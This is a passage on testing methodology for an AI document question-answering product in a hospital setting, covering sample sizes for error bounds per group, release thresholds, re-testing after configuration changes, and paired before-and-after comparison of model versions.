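An overall error rate can hide a bad result at one document length or answer position. If a tester spreads 300 answerable questions evenly over three lengths and three positions, each of the nine groups has about 33 questions. Even a group with no errors then has an upper bound of nearly 9 per cent on its error rate. Showing a rate below 1 per cent in every group would take about 2,700 independent questions. Most companies will have to accept looser limits for the groups than for the whole test, or add questions where earlier tests found a weakness. Unanswerable questions have no answer position, so the tester can split them only by length and type.

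The hospital group could set its release conditions before it sees any results. For instance, it might require a fabrication rate with an upper bound below 1 per cent, wrong answers to at most 5 per cent of answerable questions, and right answers to at least 60 per cent. The last condition excludes a product that abstains on nearly everything. Late amendments need their own error limit, because they produce confident errors that a confidence threshold probably won't catch.

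A pass applies only to the configuration the group tested. A new model can be worse on long inputs, as Claude Opus 4.7 was on MRCR. A new parser can flatten a table that the old one preserved, and a lower input limit can cut out an annex. Each change calls for another run, including a new check of the confidence threshold, because a stated confidence of 90 per cent may correspond to different accuracy in different models.

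Using the same questions before and after a change makes the comparison more sensitive, because the tester can look only at the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. Suppose 14 answers went from right to wrong after an update and 4 went from wrong to right. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time. In a test of 300 questions, overall accuracy would fall by only 3.3 percentage points, which someone comparing the two totals might dismiss as noise.
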